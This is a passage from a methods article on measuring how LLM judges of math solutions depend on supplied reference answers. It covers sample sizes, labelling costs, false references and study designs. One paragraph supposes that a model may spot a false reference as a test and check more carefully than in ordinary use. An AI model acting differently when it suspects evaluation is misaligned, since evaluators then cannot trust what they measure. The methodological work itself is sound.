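| Difference to detect (points) | Pairs that disagree (%) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 626 |
| 10 | 20 | 155 |
| 10 | 40 | 312 |
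| 30 | 40 | 33 |

Using the same solutions in both conditions saves a lot of labelling. With two separate sets and flag rates of 60% and 50%, the test would need about 385 solutions per set.

Many sample-size calculators assume separate groups, and a user may try to adapt the result to paired scores by multiplying it by one minus their correlation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) warns that this mistake is easy to make. For models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30, three common tools or formulas give 515 pairs this way, but the right number is 1,028.

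The required sample grows further when several solutions answer the same question. Kotawala multiplies the number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the average number of solutions per question and r is the correlation between changes in verdict for the same question. With three solutions per question and r = 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so the requirement rises from 155 solutions to 248, or about 83 questions.

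The 155 pairs must also all come from the group that the claim concerns, so testing reference dependence takes 155 wrong-answer items, however many sound ones the test contains. Measuring the difference in gains takes more items because it combines the uncertainty of two groups. If 20% of pairs disagree in each group, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 307 wrong-answer and 307 right-answer items. Right-answer items are so rare that many tests will only be able to detect a large difference.

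### What the test costs

With 155 items in each group, the full protocol needs 2,325 verdicts and 465 corrections from each model. A cheaper version would test every item with no answer and with the true answer, and use the matching false answer only on wrong-answer items, for a total of 1,085 verdicts. The expert labels will usually cost much more than the model's replies, so it makes little sense to drop a condition to save money once the labels exist.

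Adding labellers doesn't settle every dispute about which step is the first false one. Researchers can report localisation separately for the solutions on which independent labellers agree, but those solutions probably contain the clearest errors. They could also let labellers list every defensible choice for the first false step before any model sees the solution. These disputes hardly affect measurements of reference dependence, which require only a wrong final answer and a verdict on whether the solution contains an error.

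If labellers who know the answer overlook a subtle error in a solution that matches it, the solution goes into the sound group, and a model that finds the error is scored as raising a false alarm. A remedy is to have labellers judge each solution and record their verdict before they see the answer. This takes longer, since they can no longer use a mismatch as a signal to read more closely.

### False answers that models believe

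A model might reject an implausible false answer but accept a plausible one, so a test that uses only implausible answers can make it look more independent than it is. The judges Lee and colleagues tested generally lost more accuracy with random false references than with plausible ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the random replacement for Gianluigi Buffon was Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer, and the plausible one was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

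In the tank problem, 15 minutes is a believable answer, but a model can also reach it by an ordinary mistake. No simple mistake leads to 17 minutes, so any steps that reach it would probably look forced, but a capable model is also more likely to reject it. Testing both kinds of answer and reporting the results separately would show whether a model follows any supplied value or only plausible ones.

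False worked solutions need more care. *RFEval* (2026), which tests how models respond to misleading reasoning, screens for an error that a non-expert would find believable and an argument that supports exactly one wrong option. Ikram and colleagues let the model that writes faulty reasoning flag cases where no plausible single mistake leads to the target, which removes some of them before anyone has to read them.

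Their hidden-last-line check could also screen false solutions, but it needs a model trained to follow faulty reasoning, because strong models tend to correct the mistake. When Ikram and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to continue students' faulty reasoning without correcting it, the model reached the student's answer 21.6% of the time and the correct answer 70.4%.

A model that can solve the tank problem may also realise that a "correct answer" of 12 minutes is a test, and may then check the solution more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Researchers can search its written reasoning for remarks about a test, but finding none is only weak evidence that it didn't suspect one. It helps to give the model a place to report a doubtful reference, whether the reference is true or false. A model that writes "step 1 is wrong, and so is the reference" has done better than one that silently ignores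 the reference, and the results should distinguish the two.

If a model has memorised the answers, its score without the reference answer will be too high, and its measured dependence on the reference may be too low. Newly written problems reduce this risk, but a model can still solve them and compare its answer with the solution's. Correctly rejecting a wrong-answer solution without the reference therefore doesn't prove that the model diagnosed the error. Comparing answers is less useful for judging solutions with right final answers or for locating the exact error.

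### Choosing a design

Few studies will need every condition. The choice depends on what the researchers want to claim.

| Claim | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| The model can check reasoning without an answer key | No answer, with detection and localisation in all three groups |
| The true answer helps it examine the reasoning | True answer against no answer, on right-answer items and on localisation |
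| The value helps beyond knowing that the answer is wrong | True answer against the one-bit signal, on localisation and corrections |
| Its verdicts depend on the supplied answer | True against matching false answer, on the same wrong-answer items |
| It finds errors that aren't there when the reference disagrees | True against conflicting false answer, on sound items |
| It fits corrections to the supplied answer | Conflicting false answer against no answer, counting corrections that end at the false value |
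| It understands the candidate's mistake | A prediction of the candidate's answer for new numbers, with no answer supplied |
| It works well as a grader with a reliable answer key | True answer alone, with the mix of solutions expected in use |
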